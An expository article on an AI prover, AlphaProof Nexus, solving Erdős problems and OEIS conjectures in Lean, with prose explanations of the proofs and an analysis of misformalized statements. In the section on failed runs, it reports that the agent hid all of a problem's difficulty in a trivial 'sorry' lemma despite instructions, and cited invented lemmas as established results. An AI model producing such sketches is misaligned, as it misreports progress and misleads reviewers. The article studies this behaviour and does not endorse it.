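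The answer to part (i) follows from the answer to part (ii). For part (ii), the agent showed that for any c > 0, some set of the required kind has at least N^(1−c) members up to every large N. With c = 0.4, this is N^0.6, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √N. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out this connection, but they counted both parts because the repository states them as separate theorems and the agent found a separate proof of each. Part (iii), which asks whether the reciprocals of such a set can add up to infinity, is still open.

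Problem 138 is also still open. Its main question is whether the kth root of W(k) grows without limit. The agent's result concerns the gap between consecutive values of W(k), which Erdős also asked about. Bloom later put the main question on his list of 68, and none of the five models solved it.

The statement under number 26 is a variant of a question by Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom attribute the variant to Gérald Tenenbaum. Erdős asked whether, after a suitable shift, almost every whole number is a multiple of some member of the set. A simple counterexample by Imre Ruzsa shows that the answer is no. The variant claims only that a suitable shift can bring the share of whole numbers that are such multiples as close to 100 percent as one likes, which is harder to refute. The agent constructed a set for which this share stays below 75 percent after every shift, which refutes both versions.

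By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the run unambiguously resolved four of the seven numbered problems (26, 125, 152 and 846). Only the figure of nine can be compared with 353, because the 353 statements include several parts and variants of the same problems.

### Why the other runs failed

To find out why runs had failed, Tsoukalas and colleagues read the sketches with the highest Elo scores from a random sample of unsolved problems.

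They often found that the agent had put the entire difficulty of a problem into a single helper lemma, which restated the target in a slightly different form. For example, the twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. A sketch with this fault could look as follows:

```
lemma key_step :
    ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p ∈ {p : ℕ | p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime}, N < p := by
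  sorry

theorem twin_primes :
    {p : ℕ | p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime}.Infinite := by
  exact Set.infinite_of_forall_exists_gt key_step
```

The lemma, that there is another such prime beyond every number N, is equivalent to the theorem, that there are infinitely many such primes. The last line derives the theorem from the lemma using a standard fact from Mathlib. The file compiles and has only one gap, but it makes no progress toward a proof of the conjecture.

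Such gaps appeared despite the prompt's instruction against them. The raters should also have marked these sketches down, but gave them the highest ratings. The raters may have missed the gaps, or the other sketches in the pool may have been no better, and reading only the top sketches isn't enough to tell which.

For several problems, the best sketches relied on the invented lemmas mentioned earlier. The agent had described these lemmas as established in the literature and written `sorry` in place of each proof.

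A referee checking an informal proof would have had to look up each of these results. In Lean, the agent must prove any theorem it uses unless it is already in Mathlib, so none of these sketches could have ended up among the nine.

However, a real theorem that is missing from Mathlib causes the same difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may find a correct argument and still fail to formalize it, because it would first have to recreate standard results in Lean, which can take more work than the argument itself. Some of DeepMind's 344 failures may be of this kind. A conjecture could also, in principle, be independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that neither it nor its negation can be proved there. A run that stops after 3,000 episodes looks the same in all these cases, so it is weak evidence about how hard a problem is.

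### Three meanings of "positive density"

In two of the seven problems, the agent's first proof was correct but, because of the word "density", addressed a question that Erdős had probably not meant to ask.

The density of a set of whole numbers is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. To calculate it, one takes the share among the numbers from 1 to N and finds the value it approaches as N grows. For the even numbers, that value is 1/2. But the share does not always approach a single value. Numbers with an odd number of digits make up about 91 percent of the numbers up to 999. No four-digit numbers belong to this set, so its share falls to about 9 percent by 9,999. By 99,999 the share is back at about 91 percent, and it keeps swinging this way as N grows.

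Mathematicians have three definitions to deal with this:

- The natural density is the value that the share settles down to, if there is one. The numbers with an odd number of digits have no natural density.
- The lower density is the level that the low points approach in the long run, here 1/11.
- The upper density is the level that the high points approach, here 10/11.

This set does not have positive natural density, because its natural density does not exist, but it does have positive density under either of the other readings.

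Problem 125 had this ambiguity. Hasler and Melfi's *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4* (2024) gives Erdős's 1996 conjecture as a claim about "positive asymptotic density", and asymptotic density is normally another name for natural density. So the ambiguity was in the mathematical literature as well as the Lean file. The agent found a proof under the natural-density reading. The wording of the problem then changed to "lower density", and the agent settled that version too.

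In Problem 741(i), Erdős asked whether a set whose pairwise sums have positive density can always be split into two parts whose own sums both have positive density. The agent proved that the answer is no for natural density, according to *Erdős Problem 741*, the problem's page in Google DeepMind's repository. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the agent proved that the answer is yes in that case.

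| Reading | Problem 125: do the sums have positive density? | Problem 741(i): can one always split the set? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural density | No | No |
| Lower density | No | Open |
| Upper density | Open | Yes |

Although the questions changed after the agent had answered them, the change to problem 125 made the task harder. A set with positive natural density always has positive lower density, so a proof that the lower density is zero answers both versions. A proof that the set lacks positive natural density would not settle the lower-density version, since a set can fail to have a natural density even if its share of the whole numbers up to any point never drops below 40 percent. Commenters on Bloom's website noted that the upper density of the sums in problem 125 could still be positive.

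In problem 741(i), the change reversed the answer. The first Lean proof gave a negative answer, but the answer to the question Erdős probably meant is positive. Both proofs were valid, so further checking in Lean would not have revealed the discrepancy, and finding it took someone who knows how Erdős wrote his problems.

### Errors in the statements and how people find them

Most of the misformalizations in Formal Conjectures arose in translation, and only a small part came from ambiguous sources. Of the 291 errors that Firsching and colleagues classified, 252 were translation errors, where the original was clear but the Lean code did not match it. Such an error can be as small as one misplaced bracket. Problem 1054 asks whether the upper limit of a ratio f(n)/n is infinite, but a misplaced bracket made the Lean version take the upper limit of the claim "f(n)/n is infinite", which does not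 make sense.

Lean's number types can also make a problem ambiguous. Lean rounds division down in the natural numbers, so 1/2 × 2 equals 0, while in the rational numbers the same expression equals 1. If a problem asked for its value without specifying the type, a solver could get either answer accepted, so the repository now requires contributors to declare an answer's type separately, before the statement that uses it.

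Another 23 errors came from conventions that the source left unstated. For example, one problem on the Oxford mathematician Ben Green's well-known list of open problems concerns sets of numbers up to N. Specialists understand that N has to be large, but the first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. The density questions fit best in this group, since their original wording was acceptable to specialists but not precise enough for Lean.

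The remaining 16 errors were in the sources themselves, mostly slips made when one publication repeated a problem from another. Problem 918, about colouring infinite graphs, appears in two papers from the 1960s. One asks for subgraphs whose chromatic number is at most a certain infinite number, and the other leaves out "at most". No one noticed the difference until AlphaProof and commenters on Bloom's website found trivial solutions to versions of the problem without "at most".

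A Lean expert can usually correct a translation error by rereading the source. The other 39 errors, about 13 percent of the total, are harder to fix without someone who knows the mathematics.

Human reviewers read every contribution before it enters the repository, increasingly with help from language models that compare the Lean code with the original text. Contributors also write small theorems to test new definitions. For instance, someone who defines a new property of graphs might prove that a triangle has it and a single point does not. Tests and other supporting facts about definitions make up 36 percent of the statements in Formal Conjectures.

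The maintainers also regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on the repository, trying both to prove and to disprove the statements. When people inspect the resulting proofs, they mostly find misformalizations. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a program's reported solution to an open problem, and it is why DeepMind had experts check the statement after every success. Provers are good at finding such errors because any valid proof counts as a success. If a statement fails at n = 0 for a trivial reason, disproving it is much easier than proving a theorem about all large n.

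When the Lean version of a problem is corrected, the statement on Bloom's website is often corrected too. In its earlier version, Problem 978 was to determine whether a certain kind of polynomial f takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by any (k − 2)th power. After several attempts to write the problem in Lean, the website's version now has three extra conditions, which are needed to state the intended question.

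An error in a problem's formal statement does not always make a proof useless. The Lean version of problem 124 mistakenly included an extra assumption. The mathematician Boris Alexeev solved it using another AI prover, Aristotle, and the proof did not need the assumption, so it also worked for the correct version.

This way of finding errors works well for statements that are too easy or plainly false, because a prover soon returns a proof or a disproof and someone looks at it. It misses errors that make a statement harder than the original, because the prover then fails, as it does on most open problems. In the audit of 100 statements described earlier, 11 of the 14 faulty ones were either at least as hard as intended or impossible to prove as written. That sample contained no open problems, so the proportion may be different for them. Still, a few of the statements among DeepMind's 344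 failures probably did not match Erdős's question, and the agent's failure on those is no evidence about the problem he posed.

### What the compiler guarantees

Once SafeVerify accepts a proof, the Lean statement, exactly as written, follows from Lean's standard axioms. Adamczewski and Bloom use a similar checker, Comparator, for their own benchmark, and they name only three things they still have to trust: Lean's kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in.

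Lean's kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Firsching and colleagues mention a bug, since fixed, that made it possible to exploit the kernel. DeepMind's team also wrote out the arguments for the nine Erdős statements in ordinary mathematical prose, which gives some protection against such bugs because mathematicians can judge those versions without Lean.

People still have to check the statement, but this is much less work than checking a proof. The Lean statement of problem 125 is only a few lines long, and the experts on DeepMind's team did not have to read the failed arguments for the other 344 statements. But the reviewer has to know both what `lowerDensity` means in Lean, including how the definition behaves in unusual cases, and what Erdős meant by "density" in the 1990s.

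Somebody also has to work out how much of the original problem a theorem settles. Lean checks the two parts of problem 12 as unrelated theorems and has no information about the third part, which is still open. It checks a variant by Tenenbaum the same way as a question by Erdős. It would also accept, without warning, a new proof of a result from an old paper.

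## What the Erdős proofs show and how new they are

Lean confirms that the nine proofs are correct, but someone has to read them to learn how they work and whether mathematicians already had the ideas. This is manageable because Tsoukalas and colleagues fit prose versions of all nine into about a dozen pages, and a mathematics undergraduate would recognise most of the tools.

### Problem 138: adding k numbers to a colouring

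The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in red and blue contains k evenly spaced numbers of one colour. Bartel van der Waerden proved in 1927 that such an N exists for every k.

For k = 3, this number is 9. The following colouring of the numbers from 1 to 8 has no three evenly spaced numbers of one colour, but every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 9 does:

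```
number   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
colour   R  R  B  B  R  R  B  B
```

The agent proved that the gap between W(k) and W(k+1) is always at least k.

Its proof starts with a colouring of the numbers from 1 to W(k) − 1 in which no k evenly spaced numbers share a colour. It then colours the next k numbers so that no k + 1 evenly spaced numbers share a colour. The longer colouring ends at W(k) + k − 1, so W(k+1) is at least W(k) + k.

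The rule colours the new numbers in order. Each one is red unless that would complete a red progression of k + 1 numbers, in which case it is blue.

This could fail only if some new number n would complete a progression of k + 1 numbers whichever colour it was given. Then n − r, n − 2r, ..., n − kr would all be red for some step r, and n − b, n − 2b, ..., n − kb would all be blue for some step b.

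The original colouring has no one-colour progression of k numbers, so each of these two progressions must include at least one new number. Their last numbers, n − r and n − b, must therefore be new. Since there are only k new numbers and n is one of them, the steps r and b are at most k − 1.

The number n − rb is b steps back along the red progression and r steps back along the blue one, so it would have to be both red and blue. That is impossible, so the rule never gets stuck.

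For example, suppose k = 4, the red step is 2 and the blue step is 3. The red numbers are then 2, 4, 6 and 8 places before n, and the blue numbers are 3, 6, 9 and 12 places before it. The number 6 places before n would have to be both colours.

The bound is far below the true values:

| k | W(k) | The proof's lower bound for W(k+1) | True W(k+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 35 |
| 4 | 35 | 39 | 178 |
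| 5 | 178 | 183 | 1,132 |

It still answers Erdős's question, which was only whether the gap grows without limit. Mathematicians already had much better bounds on the size of W(k). According to a January 2026 copy of the problem's entry on Bloom's website, W(k) is at least a constant times 2^k. The gaps are therefore huge on average, but a sequence can grow that fast and still occasionally have two neighbouring terms close together, a possibility the agent's proof rules out.

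Adding numbers to a good colouring has a precedent. In 1968 Elwyn Berlekamp built colourings for the case where k − 1 is prime and lengthened them by adding k − 1 numbers, about half at each end. He relied on a special property of his colourings, whereas the agent's argument works for any colouring.

After DeepMind posted the proof, Bloom pointed out that it also works when the red and blue progressions have different lengths. He also asked what the method gives for more than two colours. With three colours, a number is a problem only if all three colours are blocked for it, so it may be possible to add more than k numbers.

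Erdős also asked two harder questions about the same numbers, and the agent's result doesn't help with either, because adding up its gaps shows only that W(k) is at least about k²/2. One question was whether W(k)/2^k grows without limit. *A new lower bound for two-color van der Waerden numbers* (Campos, Fox and Schildkraut, 2026) proves that it does by showing that W(k) is at least roughly k × 2^(k−1) for large k.

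OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the colouring for this result, a combination of several of Berlekamp's colourings. For example, when k = 11, k − 1 is 10, which is the sum of the different primes 2, 3 and 5. For each prime p, Berlekamp's method gives a pattern of colours that repeats every 2^p − 1 numbers, so the three patterns repeat every 3, 7 and 31 numbers. The new colouring makes a number red if an even number of these patterns colour it blue. It repeats every 3 × 7 × 31 = 651 numbers, and ten copies in a row contain no one-colour progression of 11 numbers, so W(11) is more than 6,510. ChatGPT also produced a proof, but Campos and colleagues wrote their own, adapted from Berlekamp's.

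The other question, for which Erdős offered $500, is whether W(k) grows faster than any exponential. It is still open for two colours, but Fox and Hunter (2026) proved that the answer is yes for three.

### Problem 125: sums that keep thinning out

Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13. Let B be the same kind of set in base 4, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21.

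The agent proved that the sums of a number from A and a number from B have lower density zero. This means that for any positive percentage, however small, there are arbitrarily large values of N for which the sums make up less than that percentage of the numbers up to N. One might expect the sums to include most whole numbers, because A has roughly x^0.63 members up to x and B has roughly x^0.5, which gives about x^1.13 pairs to cover only x numbers.

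The proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4. The first useful pair is 3^5 = 243 and 4^4 = 256.

Members of A below 243 have at most five base-3 digits, so the largest is 11111 in base 3, which is 121. Members of B below 256 have at most four base-4 digits, so the largest is 1111 in base 4, which is 85. A sum of two such members is at most 206, and any other sum includes a number that is at least 243. So none of the 36 numbers from 207 to 242 is a sum, and the sums make up at most 207/243, or about 85 percent, of the numbers below 243.

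The same gap affects larger numbers. Cutting off the last five digits of a member of A leaves a smaller member of A, which we can call a′. So every a in A equals 243a′ plus a remainder of at most 121. Likewise, every b in B equals 256b′ plus a remainder of at most 85. Adding the two gives

```
a + b = 243 × (a′ + b′) + 13 × b′ + remainders (at most 206)
```

Without the term 13 × b′, if the whole numbers were divided into blocks of 243, a sum could lie only in the first 207 places of a block whose position, a′ + b′, was itself a sum. The share of sums over a long range would then be at most 85 percent of the share over a range 243 times shorter. Repeating this argument would push the share down to zero.

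The extra term appears because 256 is 13 more than 243, and it shifts the sums. When b′ is 4, the shift is 52, which is enough to fill the gap of 36. The pair 243 and 256 therefore works only for the first step.

For later steps, the agent used pairs of powers that are closer together relative to their size. If the powers are close enough, the shift takes up only a small part of each block. The remainders from A fill at most about half of each block and those from B at most about a third, so about a sixth or more of the block stays empty.

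The first pair close enough to continue from 243 with this bound is 3^665 and 4^527, which both have 318 digits and differ by about 0.004 percent. The second step lowers the bound on the share to 84.4 percent of its previous value, or about 72 percent of all numbers up to the new limit.

There is always another pair for the next step. The ratio of the logarithms of 4 and 3 is irrational, so by a theorem of Dirichlet there are arbitrarily large powers of 3 and 4 whose ratio is as close to 1 as one likes. At each step the current limit is fixed before one chooses the pair, so one can choose a pair close enough for that limit. The agent's proof uses a reduction of only 1 percent per step, which is enough. After 1,000 steps, the share is below 0.005 percent.

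The best earlier bound was much weaker. Hasler and Melfi had shown that the lower density is at most 1015/1458, or about 69.6 percent, according to a January 2026 copy of the entry for problem 125. A third step of the agent's argument already improves on their bound.

The result also affects a broader conjecture by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li about other collections of bases. Melfi had found a counterexample with the bases 3, 9 and 81, and suggested that the conjecture might hold if no two bases shared a factor. If "positive density" means positive lower density, the agent's proof rules out that version too, since 3 and 4 have no common factor.

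The upper density is still open because the proof controls the share of numbers that are sums only at the end of each step. These points are extremely far apart, and the share might recover between them. Hasler and Melfi also proved that at least a constant times x^0.9777 of the numbers up to x are sums, so the sums can't become very rare very quickly. But x^0.9777 is a vanishing share of x, so the upper density could still be either zero or positive.

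### Problem 12: a set built in blocks

Erdős and Sárközy studied infinite sets in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 12*, the page with the formal statement, gives the known example of the squares of primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 9, 49 and 121. This set works because such a prime divides a sum of two squares only if it divides both squares.

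This example is not quite dense enough for part (i), which requires the number of members up to N to be at least a fixed multiple of √N for every large N. When N is a million, √N is 1,000 but the set has only 87 members up to N. The number of members keeps growing with N, but its ratio to √N falls towards zero.

The agent built a denser set from blocks of numbers. Each block is narrow compared with its distance from zero, and a long gap separates it from the next. The agent then had to rule out forbidden sums both when the three numbers come from the same block and when they don't.

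For numbers in different blocks, it gave each block its own prime and controlled the remainders:

| Block | Condition | Numbers that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Multiple of 3 | 3, 6, 9, … |
| Second | Multiple of 5, remainder 1 when divided by 3 | 10, 25, 40, … |
| Third | Multiple of 7, remainder 1 when divided by 3 or by 5 | 91, 196, 301, … |

The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that numbers with the required remainders exist. They come at regular intervals, so the agent could place a block as far out as it needed.

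Suppose a is in the first block, b is in a later one, and c is in any block. Then b leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, and c leaves 0 or 1, so b + c leaves 1 or 2. Since a is a multiple of 3, it cannot divide b + c. The same argument works for the later blocks with their own primes.

For three numbers in one block, the agent used the fact that the block is narrow. If the block starts at P, all its members lie between P and 1.1P, so b + c is at most 2.2P and therefore less than 3a. The only multiple of a it could equal is 2a, which would put a halfway between b and c. To prevent this, the agent filled the block with numbers chosen so that no three are evenly spaced.

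The pattern is the set A from problem 125, stretched and moved to the right place. If x, y and z are in A and x + z = 2y, then 2y has only the digits 0 and 2 in base 3. Adding x and z involves no carrying, so both must have a 1 wherever 2y has a 2 and a 0 everywhere else, as y does, which makes all three equal.

The proof doesn't need this pattern. The problem forbids a from dividing the sum of two *larger* members, and if b and c are both larger than a, their sum is more than 2a. It is also less than 3a, so it can't be a multiple of a. Any numbers in the block with the right remainders would do. Lean checks only that each step is valid, so it doesn't detect unnecessary ones.

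The last part of the proof is to count the set's members. The number of members in each block is about the square root of the number where the next block starts. If N is just before the next block, the set therefore has at least about √N members up to N. If N is inside a block, the members of the previous block are enough to keep the count above a fixed multiple of √N.

Part (ii) requires a much denser set, with more than N^(1−c) members for every c > 0 once N is large. The agent used the same design but replaced the pattern with one based on a construction by Felix Behrend. Behrend's construction uses the coordinates of points on a high-dimensional sphere as the digits of whole numbers. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so no three of these points are evenly spaced along a line, and no three of the corresponding numbers are evenly spaced.

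Again, the pattern is unnecessary. Filling each block with every number that has the right remainders gives a denser set than either of the agent's. With suitable distances between the blocks, this simpler construction solves both parts.

Three later papers, by Tomasz Schoen, by Stephan Baier, and by Christian Elsholtz and Stefan Planitzer, had made partial progress on these questions. After DeepMind shared the agent's solutions, someone noticed that a minor change to the construction in Erdős and Sárközy's original 1970 paper was enough to answer both.

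Part (iii), the question about reciprocals, probably needs a different idea. In the block design, the required remainders allow one number in 3 in the first block, then one in 15, one in 105 and one in 1,155. The reciprocals in each block add up to at most about a tenth of that block's fraction, so the total over all blocks is finite.

### Problem 846: triangles that become lines

The agent's solution to problem 846 turns a question about points and lines into one about networks. Erdős considered infinite sets of points in which any n points include at least a fixed share with no three on a line. The agent built such a set that cannot be split into finitely many parts, each with no three points on a line.

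It starts with an infinite list of numbers. For every pair x and y from the list, it marks the point

```
(x + y,  x² + xy + y²)
```

For the numbers 1, 2 and 4, the pair 1 and 2 gives the point (3, 7), 1 and 4 gives (5, 21), and 2 and 4 gives (6, 28). The line from the first point to the second rises by 14 over a horizontal distance of 2, and the line from the second to the third rises by 7 over a distance of 1. Both slopes are 7, so the three points lie on one line. Any three numbers give points on one line in this way, and its slope is always the sum of the three numbers.

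If the numbers are drawn as dots and the pairs as links between them, each link corresponds to a point in the plane, and the three links of a triangle correspond to three points on a line. The agent used numbers that grow extremely fast, the nth being 100 raised to the power 4^n, so that no other three points lie on a line.

The set satisfies Erdős's condition because, for any n links, one can divide the dots into two groups so that at least half of the links run from one group to the other. No triangle has all three of its links between the two groups, so any n points in the set include at least n/2 with no three on a line.

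But the set cannot be split as Erdős asked. Splitting the points into finitely many parts is the same as colouring the links with finitely many colours. By Ramsey's theorem, if every two dots in an infinite network are linked, any such colouring contains a triangle whose links are all one colour. With two colours, six dots are enough to guarantee such a triangle. The three points that correspond to the triangle's links lie on a line and belong to the same part.

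This proof is elegant, but its result has the weakest claim to be new. An internal OpenAI model found the result independently, and Putterman, Sawhney and Valiant published that solution in a separate paper. Commenters on Bloom's website also noticed that the result follows from an argument in a 2024 paper by Reiher, Rödl and Sales. The answer was therefore implicit in the literature before DeepMind's run, although the problem was still listed as open.

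### The other four proofs

The proof for the variant of problem 26 also uses the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The agent had to find a set whose reciprocals add up to infinity, but where adding any k to every member gives numbers whose multiples fall well short of covering all whole numbers. It chose a list of primes, all at least 29, and built the set so that adding k turns every member from some point on into a multiple of the kth prime. All multiples of those later members are then multiples of that prime, so they make up at most 1/29 of the whole numbers. The multiples of the earlier members add at most another 30 percent.

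The total is below 34 percent for every k, much less than the 75 percent in the formal theorem. Ruzsa's counterexample to Erdős's original question relied on the same theorem about remainders. The agent's main addition was a way to limit the contribution of the earlier members.

Problem 152 is about Sidon sets, such as {1, 2, 5, 7}, in which different pairs have different sums. The ten sums for this set are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14. Of these, 12 and 14 are isolated because no other sum is exactly one more or one less. The agent proved that a Sidon set with n members has at least (n² − 100n − 16)/16 isolated sums.

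The formula gives no information when n is below 101, but for very large sets it guarantees that about an eighth of all the sums are isolated. Erdős had asked only whether their number grows without limit. The proof counts how often two sums are 1, 2 or 3 apart, does the same for the differences between members of the set, and combines the counts so that the unknown quantities cancel. This leaves a comparison between the number of sums, at least n²/2, and the number of differences, at most n².

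In problem 741(i), the agent had to split a set into two parts so that the sums from each part have positive upper density. It cut the number line into intervals, each far longer than all the earlier ones together, and assigned the set's members in successive intervals alternately to the two parts. With suitable intervals, most of the members up to the end of an interval belong to the part assigned that interval, and this happens infinitely often for both parts. If the original set has positive upper density, each part therefore has it too, and so do the sums from each part. Otherwise, the agent counted the sums directly. Up to the end of each interval, sums that involve a member of the other part are too few to account for all the sums from the whole set, so the sums from the part assigned that interval must make up a fixed share of the whole numbers.

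For problem 741(ii), the agent needed a set in which every whole number is either a member or the sum of two members, but that cannot be split into two equally useful parts. It removed nearly every number in certain ranges. In the first range, roughly 550 to 1,101, only 1,000 remains. To make 1,100 or 1,101 from two members, the larger one has to be at least 550, so it must be 1,000. Only one part can contain 1,000, so the other cannot make either number.

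Later ranges work the same way, with longer runs of numbers that depend on a single survivor. The sums from one of the two parts must miss infinitely many of these runs, leaving arbitrarily long gaps.

### What kind of mathematics this is

Five of the nine proofs, those for both parts of problem 12, the variant of 26, 741(ii) and 846, each construct a single example. Three of the others prove something about every colouring, every Sidon set or every set with enough sums, and the proof for problem 125 is about one particular set.

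The methods overlap a good deal. Seven of the proofs, all except those for 138 and 152, use a sequence of rapidly growing scales, which lets the agent deal with one scale at a time. Three proofs rely on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The most recent of the named tools, Behrend's construction, dates from 1946. None of the proofs introduces a new theory or a concept that mathematicians are likely to use elsewhere.

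Known techniques can still be hard to combine. In problem 12(i), the agent had to choose the position, width and number of members of every block so that several inequalities all held. It added 20 to the block number in an exponent because one of the inequalities fails for the early blocks otherwise. A person writing in prose might say only that the inequality holds for large enough block numbers, but in Lean the agent had to make the construction work from the first block, and the compiler could reject any numbers that failed.

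The proofs also show that an argument can pass this check without being the simplest available. The unnecessary patterns in problem 12 make both proofs longer, and in part (ii) the pattern accounts for much of the difficulty. Removing them would also make it easier to see why the result is true.

### How many of the answers are new

Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the nine problems as open at the time of the run, but they acknowledge links to earlier work that came to light later. A solution to problem 846 already followed from published work. The answers to both parts of problem 12 needed only a small change to a construction from 1970, though nobody seems to have published that change. The solution to the variant of problem 26 extends a known counterexample.

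They report no earlier or independent solution for the other five: 125, 138, 152 and both parts of 741. Problem 125 is the easiest of these to compare with earlier work, because mathematicians had published bounds and the agent reduced the best one from 69.6 percent to zero. The proof for 138 is the shortest of the nine, and surprisingly, nobody had recorded it.

DeepMind's results are also on a public wiki where Terence Tao and others track AI's contributions to Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the wiki's entries through the end of June 2026. Formalization, collaboration between people and AI, and literature searches each had more entries than AI working alone. In many cases, then, AI has helped by finding or checking an answer that somebody already had.

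The same paper warns against reading such counts as success rates. In another project it discusses, an AI system screened 700 conjectures marked as open on Bloom's website, and people then evaluated its answers. The 13 successes included both new solutions and answers found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 conjectures were open. DeepMind's figure of 9 out of 353 is easier to interpret, because every success is a complete proof that the agent wrote itself. But it counts problems 846 and 125 equally, although only 846 already had an answer implicit in published work.

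## The test on 492 OEIS conjectures

DeepMind's other large run used conjectures from the OEIS, the encyclopedia of number sequences. Gemini chose these problems and translated them into Lean, whereas in the Erdős test the agent tried every Lean statement that volunteers had written.

Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures. They asked Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting and well suited to automated proof but neither trivial nor famous, and a Gemini-based agent wrote them in Lean. Eight were incompatible with a newer version of Lean, which left 492. The full-featured agent proved 44 of these, or 8.9 percent. The count includes only conjectures that human reviewers confirmed were stated correctly in Lean and had no previously published proof.

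The rate is more than three times the 2.5 percent for the Erdős problems. But Gemini had already discarded about four in five of the conjectures, partly because they looked hard to prove, so the rate is weak evidence of how AlphaProof Nexus would do on OEIS conjectures in general.

### Checking a definition against known terms

DeepMind had 500 machine translations, any of which could easily be wrong. The OEIS offers an easy check because every entry lists the first terms of its sequence. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove "test lemmas" stating that the Lean definition produces those terms.

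OEIS's *A051293*, for example, counts the nonempty subsets of {1, 2, …, n} whose elements have a whole number as their average. The sequence begins 1, 2, 5, 8, 15, 26, 45, 76. A Lean definition with three test lemmas could look like this:

```
def a (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 n).powerset.filter
    fun S => S.Nonempty ∧ S.card ∣ ∑ i ∈ S, i).card

lemma test_1 : a 1 = 1 := by sorry
lemma test_2 : a 2 = 2 := by sorry
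lemma test_3 : a 3 = 5 := by sorry
```

The condition after `∧` requires the number of elements to divide their sum, which is the same as having a whole-number average.

If the translator left out `S.Nonempty`, the definition would include the empty set, because its sum and its number of elements are both 0, and 0 counts as a divisor of 0. Then `a 1` would be 2, and the agent could not prove the first lemma. If the translator instead computed the average with Lean's division for natural numbers, which rounds down, every average would be a whole number and the sequence would begin 1, 3, 7. The agent could then prove the first lemma but not the second.

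A wrong definition can agree with the right one on every term tested. For example, joining n points on a circle with straight lines in every possible way divides the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 31 regions as n goes from 1 to 6. A definition that doubles each term would match only the first five terms.

Test lemmas also don't check the conjecture itself, since they cover only the sequence. The results in Adamczewski's *OEIS OPEN* show that at least two of the 492 statements have serious faults in how they express the conjecture. In A145062, Neil Sloane conjectured that a sequence matches one in a figure in someone else's work, apart from a shift. The Lean file defined the figure's sequence as a copy of the first, so the conjecture became the claim that a sequence equals itself. A383466 is about the largest number of regions that overlapping five-pointed stars can make. Its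 Lean file replaced the drawings with plain numbers and capped each one at the conjectured maximum. Both Lean statements are easy to prove, but the proofs give no evidence about the original conjectures.

### Subsets with a whole-number average

DeepMind wrote out two of its OEIS proofs in ordinary prose, and one of them concerns A051293. When n is 4, eight subsets qualify:

| Size k | Subsets of that size | Those with a whole-number average | One in k would be |
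|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | {1,3}, {2,4} | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1 | none | 0.25 |

Benoit Cloitre conjectured a formula for how the count a(n) grows. Adamczewski dates the conjecture to 2003, while the DeepMind paper gives 2002 in one place and 2022 in another. The version that the agent proved is

```
a(n) = (2ⁿ⁺¹ / n) × (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵ + error)
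```

where the error shrinks faster than 1/n⁵. The formula is already very accurate at n = 36, where the true count is 3,933,915,348:

| Part of the formula used | Estimate for n = 36 | Too low by |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ⁺¹/n alone | 3,817,748,708 | 3.0% |
| With the 1/n term | 3,923,797,283 | 0.26% |
| With all terms up to 541/n⁵ | 3,933,903,055 | 0.0003% |

The proof starts from the last column of the subset table. Dividing the sum of k numbers by k can leave k different remainders. If all of them were equally common, one in k subsets of size k would have remainder 0 and therefore a whole-number average. For n = 4, this gives an estimate of 8.58 subsets in total, while the actual total is 8.

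The agent had to show that the remainders are spread evenly enough for the prediction to work. It used roots of unity, which are complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle. Each subset's sum corresponds to one of k points on the circle. If the sums were spread evenly, the arrows from the center to those points would cancel out, so whatever is left over measures the unevenness. The agent proved that the total error from this unevenness is at most 2n × 2^(n/2). For n = 100, that is about 2 × 10¹⁷, far smaller than the count of about 2.6 × 10²⁸.

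What remains is to add up the predictions for all sizes. By a standard identity, their total is

```
(2¹ − 1)/1 + (2² − 1)/2 + (2³ − 1)/3 + … + (2ⁿ − 1)/n
```

For large n, each later term is nearly twice the one before it, so the total is close to twice the last term, or 2ⁿ⁺¹/n. The other terms in Cloitre's formula correct for the changing denominators. To confirm these terms, the agent compared the formula's growth from j − 1 to j with 2^j/j, the amount it should grow by. The two differ by at most 100,000 × 2^j / j⁷, and these differences add up to too little to affect any coefficient.

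The coefficients 1, 1, 3, 13, 75 and 541 count the ways to rank 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 objects when ties are allowed. Cloitre conjectured that the pattern continues for any number of terms, but the Lean theorem stops at 541. The OEIS entry also puts the error term outside the brackets. Taken literally, this would mean that the formula's error shrinks to zero, but the error is already 12,293 at n = 36 and keeps growing. The Lean version sensibly puts the term inside the brackets. No test lemma could have settled where the term belongs, because every version of the conjecture is about the same sequence.

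### An eighth root with whole-number coefficients

The other proof, for A228143, settles a 2018 conjecture by Peter Bala about the Apéry numbers, which begin 1, 5, 73, 1445. Each term of A228143 is the determinant of a square grid of Apéry numbers, where each row starts one place further along the list than the row above. The 2-by-2 grid has rows (1, 5) and (5, 73), so its determinant is 1 × 73 − 5 × 5 = 48. The next term is 161,856.

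Bala used these terms as the coefficients of a power series and replaced x with x/3, which gives

```
1 + 16x + 17984x² + …
```

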